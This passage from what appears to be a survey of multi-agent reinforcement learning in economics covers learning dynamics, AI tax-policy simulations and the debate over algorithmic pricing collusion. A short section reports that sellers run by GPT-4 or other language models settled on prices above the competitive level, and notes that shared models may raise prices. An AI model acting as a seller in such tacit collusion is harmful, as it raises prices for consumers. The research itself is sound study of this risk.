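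The guarantee also covers only averages. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that average play can converge while day-to-day play cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic. A simulated market could have a steady average price of 5 without ever trading at 5. In games with several states, even the link between regret and equilibrium breaks down, as the hardness results for independent learners showed.

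Some markets have enough structure for more. In a *potential game*, a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by changing its own action. The two apple farms are an example. With a price of $12-(q_1+q_2)$ and costs of $q^2/2$, the function is

$$\Phi = 12(q_1+q_2)-\tfrac32(q_1^2+q_2^2)-q_1q_2 .$$

Its slope in $q_1$ is $12-3q_1-q_2$, which is also the slope of the first farm's profit, and the same holds for the second farm. If both farms adjust their crates in small steps toward higher profit, they move toward the maximum of this shared function, where each brings 3 crates. According to Bichler and colleagues, learning also converges in games with *strategic complements*, in which more of one player's action makes more of another's worthwhile. The argument for the farms assumes that neither reacts to the other's past behaviour, but pricing algorithms with a memory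 can react to what their rivals did before.

### Why no learning rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

Since the 1950s, game theorists have looked for a learning rule that always leads to a Nash equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved some of the first negative results in 2003, for *uncoupled* rules, in which players adjust without using the other players' payoffs. Independent learners follow rules of this kind.

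Milionis and colleagues proved that in some games, no rule that is deterministic, has no memory and changes strategies continuously can lead players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even if they know one another's payoffs. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all mixed strategies. Because the loop has a hole and the space does not, no rule can carry every starting point smoothly to the loop while leaving the loop itself in place, just as a drumhead can't be pushed onto its rim without tearing. Some starting points must therefore end up elsewhere, for instance in a cycle. They extended the result to approximate equilibria, in which players could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

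Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* how much this leaves open. The rock-paper-scissors variant depends on an exact numerical coincidence in its payoffs, which almost all games lack, and the theorem uses a strict definition of convergence. For games without such coincidences, players can converge by picking one Nash equilibrium and moving straight toward it. But they must first compute that equilibrium, which is the hard problem they hoped learning would solve. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that for every rule that always converges, a fast way to compute its individual steps would imply a fast way to compute Nash equilibria. They prove that two families of convergent rules are hard to compute under standard assumptions, but leave the general conjecture open.

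Milionis and colleagues note that a randomised rule can reach approximate equilibria almost surely. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies simple rules that react to the last round of play. With four or more players, no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, in every game that has one. But in most games that have a pure equilibrium, many players and few actions, players reach one by sometimes keeping their action and otherwise switching to a best response.

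These theorems concern all games at once, so they do not show that a given market will fail to settle. But they do mean that a modeller still has to check the end point, whichever algorithm they choose.

### Taxes for citizens who learn

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a government and its citizens together. Four or ten citizens move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. They differ in how much they earn per house. At the start of each of a simulation's ten tax years, the government sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and it shares the revenue equally among the citizens. A citizen's utility rises with after-tax income and falls with work. The government maximises either equality times productivity or a sum of the citizens' utilities that gives poorer citizens more weight.

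As a check, Zheng and colleagues first used a one-step economy in which a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal taxes. The learned taxes closely matched it. In the full simulation, the learned taxes beat the formula, even though the researchers had tuned its main parameter to do as well as possible:

| Citizens | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
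| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

These are averages over ten random seeds. The four-citizen schedule looks odd, with the highest rates on middle incomes and low rates on either side. The citizens learned to exploit it by moving income between years. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), compared learned taxes with no taxes and reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage over Saez's formula to the formula's assumption that one person's reaction to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder makes that builder buy less wood and stone, which lowers the gatherers' incomes. The effect is plausible, but their example with four citizens has one builder and three gatherers. That builder has the buying power of a monopsonist, so the effect may be much stronger than in an economy with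 thousands of builders. The gains were smaller with ten citizens, which is consistent with this concern, but two population sizes are not enough to settle the question. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to real tax policy.

Curry and colleagues simulated 100 consumers, ten firms and a government, with one shared network for each group. Consumers choose where and how long to work and what to buy. Firms set prices and wages, and if a good runs short, the simulation rations it. Without staged training, the economy collapsed much more often into a state with hardly any work or production.

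Even with staged training, most runs of a closed economy ended near that state. The economy became active when Curry and colleagues added an export market that buys a limited quantity of each good at any price the firm sets above a minimum. They added it partly to keep firms from getting stuck at prices nobody would pay. A buyer who ignores the price is a large assumption to make for the sake of training, and some firms learned to charge high prices and rely on exports.

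The open economy reached many different outcomes. Social welfare under learned taxes ranged from about 3,000 to 4,000, and some outcomes were worse than the 3,160 reached with the best fixed tax rate. When Curry and colleagues retrained one group at a time with the others frozen, the extra gains were below 3% of the original training gain for consumers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government. This test covers only whole groups, so a single consumer might still gain by deviating alone.

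### Learning firms among firms with rules of thumb

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, by Simone Brusatin and colleagues, starts from an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many individuals follow rules set by the modeller. The model has 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make machines, and a bank. A consumer-goods firm raises its price a little if it sells out while charging less than average, and lowers it if it has unsold goods while charging more than average.

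Brusatin and colleagues replaced between one and 20 of these firms with Q-learners that maximise profit. A learner sees only how its price compares with the average and how its output compares with demand. Shoppers visit a few firms at random and buy from the cheapest first, so the number of visits sets the degree of competition.

A lone learner uses the two strategies described earlier. It exploits its market power when shoppers make two visits, and when they make five it dumps, undercutting its rivals to take their business. Three or more learners sharing one Q-table adopt a third strategy, in which they charge about the market price, produce moderate amounts and earn far less. Brusatin and colleagues call this perfect competition, but they use the term loosely, since nothing in the simulation makes the learners price-takers.

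Giving each learner its own Q-table changes the result. Three learners all continue to dump. With four or more, some dump while others charge the market price, and with 15 a group with market power also appears. Total profits are higher than with a shared table for every number of learners. The economy's total output rises however many learners there are. It fluctuates less when learners charge the market price but more when they dump, because dumping bankrupts firms that follow the old rules.

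### Simulations since 2025

Gabriele and colleagues tested whether simulations with learning households reproduce results that economists trust. The households choose how much of their wealth to consume, share one network, and earn returns and wages that depend on everyone's capital and labour. With one household, the simulation reproduces the standard textbook model of business cycles. With twenty identical households and random unemployment, it comes close to Krusell and Smith's economy. Average capital next year is almost a linear function of average capital this year, and poorer households consume a larger share of their wealth.

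*JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the program for graphics processors, making it 75 to 724 times faster than the original with PPO. It trains in tens of seconds and can handle 200,000 households, though these still share one network, so only one policy is learning. The speed makes new experiments practical, such as one that gave households different returns on capital and trained the model 110 times in about two hours. The Gini index of wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same and 1 when one household owns everything, rose from 0.20 to 0.72 as returns became more unequal. In most rich countries it is between 0.6 and 0.8.

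Matching Krusell and Smith is a less demanding test than it looks. Before training, when the network set consumption at about half of wealth regardless of circumstances, a straight line already explained 84% to 95% of the variation in next year's capital. The original Gini of 0.25 comes from a model with more patient households, so it is not directly comparable. The level of capital would be a stricter test. We calculate that households with these parameters would hold about 11.3 units each if they faced no risk, while the trained households hold about 13. Some of the difference is sensible saving against unemployment, but only an exact solution could show how much.

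Researchers also cannot use this economy to test whether learners have too much influence on prices. A household that saves more lowers the return on its capital and raises its wage. For a household with average capital and labour, these two effects on income cancel exactly, no matter how few households there are. A single learner can therefore reproduce the textbook model even though it is not a price-taker. In Chen and Zhang's labour market, by contrast, a single learner became a monopsonist.

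Financial markets are the other main application. A *market maker* continually offers to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. It loses money to traders who know the price is about to move. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, trained several competing market makers with centralised training and decentralised execution. The market makers differ in what they know and how much risk they accept, and their offers and the incoming orders determine the price. A parameter sets what share of those orders reacts to the asset's true value.

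Informed orders hurt market makers' profits most when there were few of them. As their share grew, profits tended to rise, which Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin attribute to prices following the true value more closely. The rise was uneven, which they explain partly by randomness in the learning.

The simpler market in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) can be used to study competition between market makers, but not how their trading helps to discover a price. The learners compete for orders, but the asset's price follows its own random process and every batch of orders splits evenly into buying and selling, so orders contain no information about the price.

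### Does the algorithm decide the result?

Agent-based modellers distrust equilibrium. In their view, firms in an economy misjudge demand, fail and harm other firms, and the least realistic part of standard models is the assumption that everyone has already found the best reply to everyone else. The weakness of their own models has been that someone has to invent the rules of thumb the agents follow. Learning appears to solve this problem, since the modeller specifies a firm's objective and training finds the behaviour.

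Equilibrium modellers object that replacing invented behavioural rules with learning programs only moves the arbitrariness into the design of the programs. Agents can fall short of the best decision in endless ways, a problem economists call the "wilderness of bounded rationality". If results depend on the algorithm, the random seed and the tuning, a learning program is just another invented rule that is less transparent than the rules it replaces.

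Much of the evidence supports the objection. In Brusatin and colleagues' economy, three learners either compete or dump, depending only on whether they share a table. Gabriele and colleagues found that PPO did badly with few households and DDPG with many, while soft actor-critic did well throughout. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) compares four algorithms in the same tax game. The trained government varied its actions less under two of them, but the comparison covers only one episode. Rawat adds that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any outward sign.

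In some studies, the choice of random seed affects the results less than the objection implies. The AI Economist's advantage over Saez's formula was statistically significant across ten seeds. Montagnani and colleagues' Gini of 0.20 had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, which is too large for the estimate to be precise but small compared with the rise to 0.72.

Training can also reach different end points because the economy has several equilibria, rather than because the method is at fault. Curry and colleagues point out that the usual linear approximations may pick one of these equilibria arbitrarily. If no agent can gain by deviating at any of the end points, the differences come from the economy, and an equilibrium modeller would have to deal with them too. If some agent can gain, the training has stopped too early or gone wrong. Few of these studies test whether individual agents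 can gain by deviating. Mastio and colleagues did so for their sellers and found them close to a Nash equilibrium.

The agent-based studies have a gap too. Realistic behaviour out of equilibrium requires realistic learning, but none of these studies compares its learners' mistakes with those of real firms or households. In Brusatin and colleagues' simulation, firms train for half a million periods before the measurements begin. Such a simulation can support only claims about how an economy of well-trained firms behaves, including its bankruptcies and slumps. Even those claims need tests with a second algorithm, and with both separate and shared policies, before the results can be attributed to the economy rather than to the learning method.

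## Markets with few sellers: where independent learners settle

When a market has only two or three sellers, each one's price strongly affects the others' sales. A seller whose algorithm treats its rivals as part of a fixed environment therefore misreads much of its data. In many simulations, sellers profit from this mistake because they end up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody designed them to cooperate and they cannot communicate.

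In a market with so few sellers, the *competitive* price is the one in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, not the price-taking one. The *collusive* price is the one a cartel would choose to maximise joint profit. Independent learners often settle on prices between the two, but researchers disagree about why. The reason matters to modellers because a price caused by an estimation error may disappear when someone improves the software.

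### Two Q-learners and a price war

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices against each other. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even when costs or demand differed between firms and when the number of firms changed. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. This matters for competition policy because economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms defend in this way.

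Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment. Two firms with a unit cost of 1 simultaneously choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Customers can also buy nothing, and firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A cartel would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 per firm. Each firm's state consists of both prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states and a Q-table with 3,375 entries. The step size is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. Firms sometimes try a random price, but less often as training goes on.

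Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi^N$ is the Nash profit and $\pi^M$ is the cartel profit. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel, and their firms reached about 0.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same formula with prices in place of profits and found an average of 0.67 over 1,024 pairs. The two figures agree. By our own calculation, firms that both charge the corresponding price of 1.775 have a profit gain of 0.86, because profit changes little near the cartel price. A modeller who compares studies should check which measure each one uses.

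To see what kept the price high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained firm to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then returned to their old level. In the replication, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. On average, the cut earned the firm 0.035 more in the first round, but the price war that followed cost it 0.208 in discounted profit. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

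This is the evidence for *learned punishment*, in which a policy responds to a rival's price cut with a low price of its own. A policy can do this because the state includes last round's prices. The Q-value of cutting then includes the profit lost in the price war that follows, so a patient firm earns more by keeping its price unchanged.

### What happens when the policies are frozen

Calvano and colleagues tested each firm against the partner it had trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead switched learning off and matched firms from different training runs. Across 2,000 random pairings, the price index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. Even when the firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, the index reached only 0.138.

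An index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 0.2 if both firms charge the average price. That gain is close to what Calvano and colleagues found when they re-matched firms and let them keep learning. Their firms partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands more rounds. A trained policy therefore fits only the effective environment created by the partner it trained with.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the price wars work as punishment. When they forced a firm to raise its price, the rival responded with the same kind of price war in 960 of 1,024 pairs. They then had each trained firm play against a scripted rival that charges a high price until the firm undercuts it, and the Nash price forever after. Within four rounds, 77% of the firms undercut this rival and started a permanent price war.

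In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. This test cannot rule out punishment, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat it as pivotal. Suppose two sellers each charge a high price if both chose the same price last time, and a low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Every state leads back to high prices, but for some payoffs this rule, known as *win-stay, lose-shift*, is a Nash equilibrium in which the punishment deters price cuts.

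Best responses provide stronger evidence. If the partner's policy is held fixed, a firm's best policy can be computed exactly, and on average it earned 17.5% more than the policy the firm had learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best response, and only one pair consisted of two such firms. At the average price, a 17.5% gain would raise a firm's profit from 0.322 to about 0.378 a round, which is more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit. The price wars therefore deter a single cut followed by a return to the old policy, but not a well-planned series of cuts.

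Part of this gain may come from unfinished training, since it fell to 10.4% in five pairs that trained until their policies stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the rest to fading exploration. Firms stop visiting states away from their usual prices, so the Q-table entries for those states stay inaccurate and the firms never discover the better plan. Consistent with this, a finer price grid with the same amount of training lowered the index from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

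### Linked estimation errors

Sellers without memory cannot punish a rival, because their policies cannot depend on past prices. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that such sellers may still cooperate. Their basic example is a game about paying into a common pool, but its payoffs also fit two sellers who choose between a high and a low price. In one version, each earns 3.6 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.8 and the other 1.8. The low price earns 0.2 more whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge it.

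We can follow the mechanism in a simplified version where sellers care only about the current round. Each seller keeps one estimate per price, chooses the price with the higher estimate, and moves that estimate 5% of the way toward the profit it has just earned. Suppose a few lucky tests have led seller A to prefer the low price:

| Round | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) | Prices (A, B) | Profits (A, B) |
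|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40, 3.45 | 3.40, 3.35 | low, high | 3.8, 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.40, 3.47 | 3.32, 3.35 | low, low | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3.40, 3.39 | 3.32, 3.28 | high, high | 3.6, 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.41, 3.39 | 3.33, 3.28 | high, high | 3.6, 3.6 |

In round 1, A's low price makes B's high price look bad, so B switches to the low price. In round 2, both earn only 2 and lower their estimates for the low price. Neither charges the high price in that round, so neither revises its estimate for it. That estimate still reflects the time when both prices were high, so both sellers return to the high price together, and A never finds out what the high price earns against a rival charging the low one.

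The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each one's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The cycle looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, although neither seller remembers what the other did.

More exploration breaks the link, because sellers then test the high price while the rival is charging the low one. Let $g$ be the profit of a seller whose rival undercuts it, so that the four profits in the table are $2g$, $2$, $2+g$ and $g$ with $g = 1.8$. For sellers who start with identical estimates and learn in very small steps, cooperation can last only if the share of random choices is below

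$$\bar\varepsilon = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}} .$$

This is 67% for $g = 1.8$ but just under 10% for $g = 1.1$. Accordingly, in simulations with 10% random choices, Q-learners settled on the low price only when $g$ was small.

### Updating every price at once

The problem also disappears under what economists call *synchronous updating*, in which a seller revises its estimates for all prices after every round, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example, the low price would have earned 0.2 more in every round. The gap between the two estimates therefore moves steadily toward 0.2 in favour of the low price, and both sellers end up charging it.

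Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners who update all actions at the same rate find the best action in any game where one action is always best. With little enough exploration, they also reach the Nash equilibrium in games where players can find it by repeatedly discarding actions that are worse than some other action. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had found in simulations that synchronous updating, in which a seller revises its estimates for all prices each round, brings the prices of short-sighted sellers down to the competitive level. A seller with 15 prices also learns more from each round because it revises 15 estimates instead of one. But it has to know the demand curve and see its rival's price. A seller without this information can instead make the step size for each price inversely proportional to how often it tries that price.

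(The word "synchronous" can also describe the timing of price changes. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), for example, studies Q-learners that may or may not change their prices at the same moment.)

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to Asker and co-authors in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the decisive difference is how the programs explore. They argue that programs that try prices at random learn genuine collusion even when they update one price at a time. But Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers also explore at random and cooperate without any strategy that could punish, so random exploration is not enough to show that a high price is strategic.

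### When price tests move together

Many real sellers test a few prices, fit a demand curve to the results and charge the price that looks best, instead of using Q-learning. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) shows that this method can also lead to high prices if rivals run their tests at the same time.

Suppose seller 1's sales are

$$D_1 = a - b\,p_1 + c\,p_2 + \text{noise},$$

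and seller 1 does not see $p_2$. It varies its own price a little around the current level and fits a straight line to its sales. If the noise is unrelated to prices, the slope of that line is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D_1,p_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_1)} = -b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_1,p_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_1)} = -b + cA .$$

$A$ is the average change in the rival's price when seller 1's price is one unit higher. If the rival tends to test high prices when seller 1 does, $A$ is positive. Seller 1 then loses fewer customers during its high-price tests than it would if it raised its price alone, so it underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*.

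A seller with no costs that believes the slope is $-(b-cA)$ maximises revenue where its sales equal $(b-cA)\,p$. When both sellers are alike and charge $p$, each actually sells $a-(b-c)\,p$. Setting the two equal gives

$$p = \frac{a}{2b-c\,(1+A)} .$$

For $a = 2.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, this gives:

| $A$ | Estimated slope | Price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 1.39 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 (Nash) |
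| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 (cartel) |

If the tests always coincide, each seller measures how sales respond when both prices rise together, which is the response a cartel would use to set prices. More data make the slope estimate more precise but do not correct its error, because $A$ depends on how the tests are correlated and not on their size or number.

The resulting price is a *conjectural variations equilibrium*, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Bowley in 1924. In it, each seller does the best it can, assuming that its rival's price moves by $A$ when its own moves by 1. Economists have long objected that these assumptions seem arbitrary. Light and Wang derive them from the data that sellers collect, without requiring sellers to think about rivals. They prove that prices converge to this equilibrium when demand is not too curved and a seller's own price affects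 its sales strongly enough compared with its rivals' prices.

Sellers can test prices at the same time without agreeing to do so. Light and Wang point to platforms that limit how often sellers may update prices, repricing services that serve many sellers on one schedule, and holiday sales. If a rival tests its higher price on 75% of the days when seller 1 does, and on 25% of the other days, $A$ is 0.5.

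$A$ is zero if the tests are independent or if each seller includes its rivals' prices in the regression. Including only some rivals' prices can push prices below the Nash level. Suppose two small sellers each include a large seller's price in their regressions, but not each other's. Their tests have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with each other's, and all three sellers' tests vary by the same amount. Once a small seller controls for the large one's price, the relevant $A$ for the other small seller is $(0.3-0.7^2)/(1-0.7^2) \approx -0.37$, even though all the correlations are positive.

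### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that also leave out their rivals' prices but run independent tests. They call these sellers *oblivious* and sellers that include rivals' prices *informed*. They simulated pairs of oblivious sellers for 10,000 rounds, using the demand curve from the table above and tests that shrink over time. One run ended near the competitive price, another near the cartel price, and a third showed no clear pattern.

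The formula for the slope suggests why. In Wu and Zeevi's model, the sellers fit their demand curves to the whole price history, including the shifts both made while revising their early estimates. When the independent tests shrink too fast, those shared shifts still account for much of the variation in prices, and $A$ settles at a value that depends on chance events early in the run. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices can then converge to any of a continuum of limits. If the sellers keep testing at a constant rate, the independent variation eventually outweighs the shared shifts and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium.

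Permanent testing costs revenue. In this example, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 cost a seller 0.01 a round, or 0.4% of its Nash revenue. Informed sellers avoid this lasting cost because they learn the true demand curve. Wu and Zeevi find that these sellers always earn more in the long run than oblivious sellers in the same market, and that prices become competitive when informed sellers are present. If sellers choose between the two methods, the only equilibrium is for all to be informed.

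### What the sellers remember

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) shows that the choice of state variable can determine whether learners can reach the Nash equilibrium. The firms in Possnig's model choose quantities, like the two apple farms, and use actor-critic algorithms. He assumes that the firms' value estimates become accurate for their rivals' current policies, so estimation errors of the kind Banchio and Mantegazza describe cannot explain his results.

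He compares two kinds of memory, each with two states, A and B. In the first, the state records whether the last price was high or low. The Nash equilibrium is then stable whenever it would be stable without memory, and firms can learn it. In the second, the state switches after a low price and stays the same after a high one. Suppose both firms produce slightly less in state A, which makes A the more profitable state. A firm that produces more in A lowers the price and risks a switch to B, so it has a reason to produce less. In B it has a reason to produce more, because a low price switches the state back to A. The difference between the states therefore grows.

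With the first kind of memory, a low price leads to the same state whichever state the firms are in, so the incentive does not push output in the two states to different levels. With the second kind, in some markets with patient firms, the learners never settle at the Nash equilibrium. They may instead learn to restrict output in one state and overproduce in the other.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) reports examples in which neural-network Q-learners sell access to a shared resource. Two sellers without memory always reached the Nash equilibrium with the higher price, 0.15, although 0.05 was also an equilibrium. With longer memories, they sometimes charged more. When random exploration faded faster, two sellers with a memory of two rounds reached a price of about 0.35, and in an example with three sellers the price fell to 0.05.

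High prices can arise even if exploration never fades. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) keep exploration constant in a two-price game where sellers remember the last round. Play never settles permanently, so they measure the share of time sellers spend in each pair of strategies. The two main competing strategies are always charging the low price and win-stay, lose-shift.

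A seller abandons a strategy when noise reverses the order of two Q-values, which happens most easily where the values are close. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore predict that the strategy with the larger minimum gap will dominate. Scale profits so that a seller earns 1 from undercutting its rival and 0 when the rival undercuts it. Let $x$ be how much more each earns when both prices are high than when both are low, and let $\varepsilon$ be the exploration rate. Their condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be more stable then becomes a minimum discount factor of

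$$\delta^c = \frac{2(1-x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[2x-\varepsilon(1+x)\big]} .$$

With $x = 0.7$, the threshold is 0.54 at 10% exploration and 0.71 at 20%. Meylahn and Schäfer compared this rule with simulations of 13,680 parameter combinations. The rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure, on which always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. The rule is a heuristic, but its accuracy shows that constant exploration alone does not guarantee competitive prices.

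### Language-model sellers

Sellers can also let a language model set their prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that sellers run by GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions shifted these prices. Models have changed so much since then that these price levels are weak evidence of what current models would charge.

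In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), PPO, a conventional learner, served as a baseline and moved toward the one-round Nash equilibrium whether the sellers' goods were identical or different. High prices from language models in the same market would therefore need a different explanation.

The behaviour of a language model that reads a list of past prices depends on its earlier training and its instructions. It has no Q-table whose rarely used entries go out of date. If two sellers use the same model, their prices may move together. Wu and Zeevi mention a 2026 result by Cao and Hu that a shared AI model can raise prices above the competitive level in this way. A modeller should therefore vary the instructions and give the sellers different models before concluding that the sellers have learned to cooperate.

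### Finding the cause of a high price

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether the price wars between Calvano and colleagues' firms deter undercutting. Both sides agree that a one-round price cut is unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues also reported that about half of their pairs of firms reached a Nash equilibrium at the prices they usually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that this check considers one changed price at a time, while theirs considers every possible policy. Almost none of the audited pairs are in equilibrium by the usual definition of a best response. The pairs still charge high prices, and Banchio and Mantegazza argue that economists should count such outcomes as collusion even without deliberate punishment.

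Other findings seem to conflict only because the models differ. Constant exploration leads to competitive prices for Wu and Zeevi's sellers but not always for Meylahn and Schäfer's. Wu and Zeevi's sellers fit one demand curve to all their data, so every test improves their estimate for every price. Meylahn and Schäfer's sellers keep separate estimates for different prices and remember the last round. Sellers without memory reach a Nash equilibrium in Zai and Berry's example but often cooperate in Banchio and Mantegazza's, where the outcome depends on the payoffs and the exploration rate. Light and Wang's sellers converge to a single price, while Wu and Zeevi's may not. The difference arises because Light and Wang assume that the correlation between tests settles down and that each new estimate uses only recent data.

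The next table shows what each explanation predicts when a modeller changes the simulation and trains the sellers again.

| Change | Learned punishment | Linked estimation errors | Omitted rival prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove memory of past prices | high prices disappear | can remain | can remain |
| Make sellers care only about the current round | high prices disappear | can remain | can remain |
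| Update the estimates for all prices every round | unclear | high prices disappear if one price is always best | does not apply |
| Make price tests independent and keep running them | can remain | can remain | prices fall to the Nash level |

Re-matching frozen sellers is informative only if their policies react to past prices. A seller without memory charges the same price whoever its rival is, so its high price would persist after re-matching even if it came from an estimation error. The modeller should also vary the price grid, the length of training and the number of sellers, since each of these changed the outcome in at least one of the studies above.

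### Would firms use these algorithms?

Many economists doubt that these simulations describe real markets. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds to settle, which is more than a century if prices change every hour. At that rate, Meylahn and Schäfer's runs of 200 million rounds would take about 23,000 years. A firm would lose money while waiting for such a program to settle, and a competitor could exploit the result.

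Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, tested whether competing firms would choose settings that lead to high prices. Two designers each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, with ten possible values for each. The Q-learners then compete for 40,000 rounds in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The researchers simulated all one million combinations and found a single equilibrium between the designers, with noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. Among the combinations that neither designer could improve on without hurting the other, the highly collusive ones all gave the two Q-learners different settings. The researchers conclude that strong collusion would require the designers to coordinate.

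A seller can earn less than it would under competition if its strategy is poorly matched to its rival's. In one set of pairings of Q-learning strategies in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), one seller often earned about 0.40 a round and the other about 0.17. Under competition, each would have earned 0.22.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) answers the objection about speed. Its sellers use soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that learns about nearby prices from each observation. In the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues', they can settle on high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of cases, a one-round deviation was not profitable. In the rest, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The sellers may still be easy to exploit, because the audited Q-learners also did well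 against one-round deviations, yet a full best response to them gained 17.5% on average.

Frick also cites field evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Stations that adopted them alone saw no significant change. The rise took about two years, much less time than in the simulations. This evidence suggests that interaction between algorithms matters, but it does not identify the mechanism.

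The objection is weakest against correlated price tests, because firms already run them and need no unusual algorithm to do so. A seller could correct its estimates by tracking its rival's price, but may have little reason to. In the two-seller example with $A = 0.5$, we calculate that a seller who does this alone raises its revenue by only 0.2%. If both do it, each seller's revenue falls by 4.3%.

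## Training on past data when the market reacts to the trained policy

Most of the learners described so far collected their own experience in a simulated market, but a firm that wants to trade or set prices with a learned policy often has only records of past prices and orders. It trains the policy on part of the record, tests it on the rest (a *back-test*) and deploys it if the results are good. The training environment is stationary because recorded prices and orders cannot react to the policy, but the live market may react as soon as the firm deploys it, even if the policy never changes after that.

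### What replayed prices leave out

Suppose a trading program trains on a record in which sellers offer 500 shares at 10.00 and another 500 at 10.02. If the program buys 800 shares, the simulator fills the order from both offers, at an average price of 10.0075. A minute later, the simulator loads the next recorded offers, which start at 10.00 again because the program's purchase isn't in the record. The program can repeat the purchase ten times at the same average price. If each purchase in the live market left the offers 0.02 higher, the ten purchases would cost an average of 0.09 more per share than in the simulator.

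*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) trains its agent in a simulator of this kind and argues that this is reasonable for small orders, because they may hardly affect what other traders do next. For larger orders, *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) offers a second method, in which simulated background traders watch the price and respond to it. The drawback is that nobody knows how realistic these traders are. *ABIDES* (2019) describes a simulator for such experiments and includes a case study in which, at 10:00 a.m., one program bought a chosen fraction of the shares on offer. Larger purchases moved the price further, even though the background traders tended to pull it back toward its historical level.

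Records also cannot show what happens when other firms train similar policies on the same data. In the cobweb example, growers plant 5 crates out of habit and sell at a price of 5, although a price-taker would plant 6. A program trained on their record learns to plant 20% more, which would raise profit by 2.9%. A single small grower who uses the program will gain almost exactly that much.

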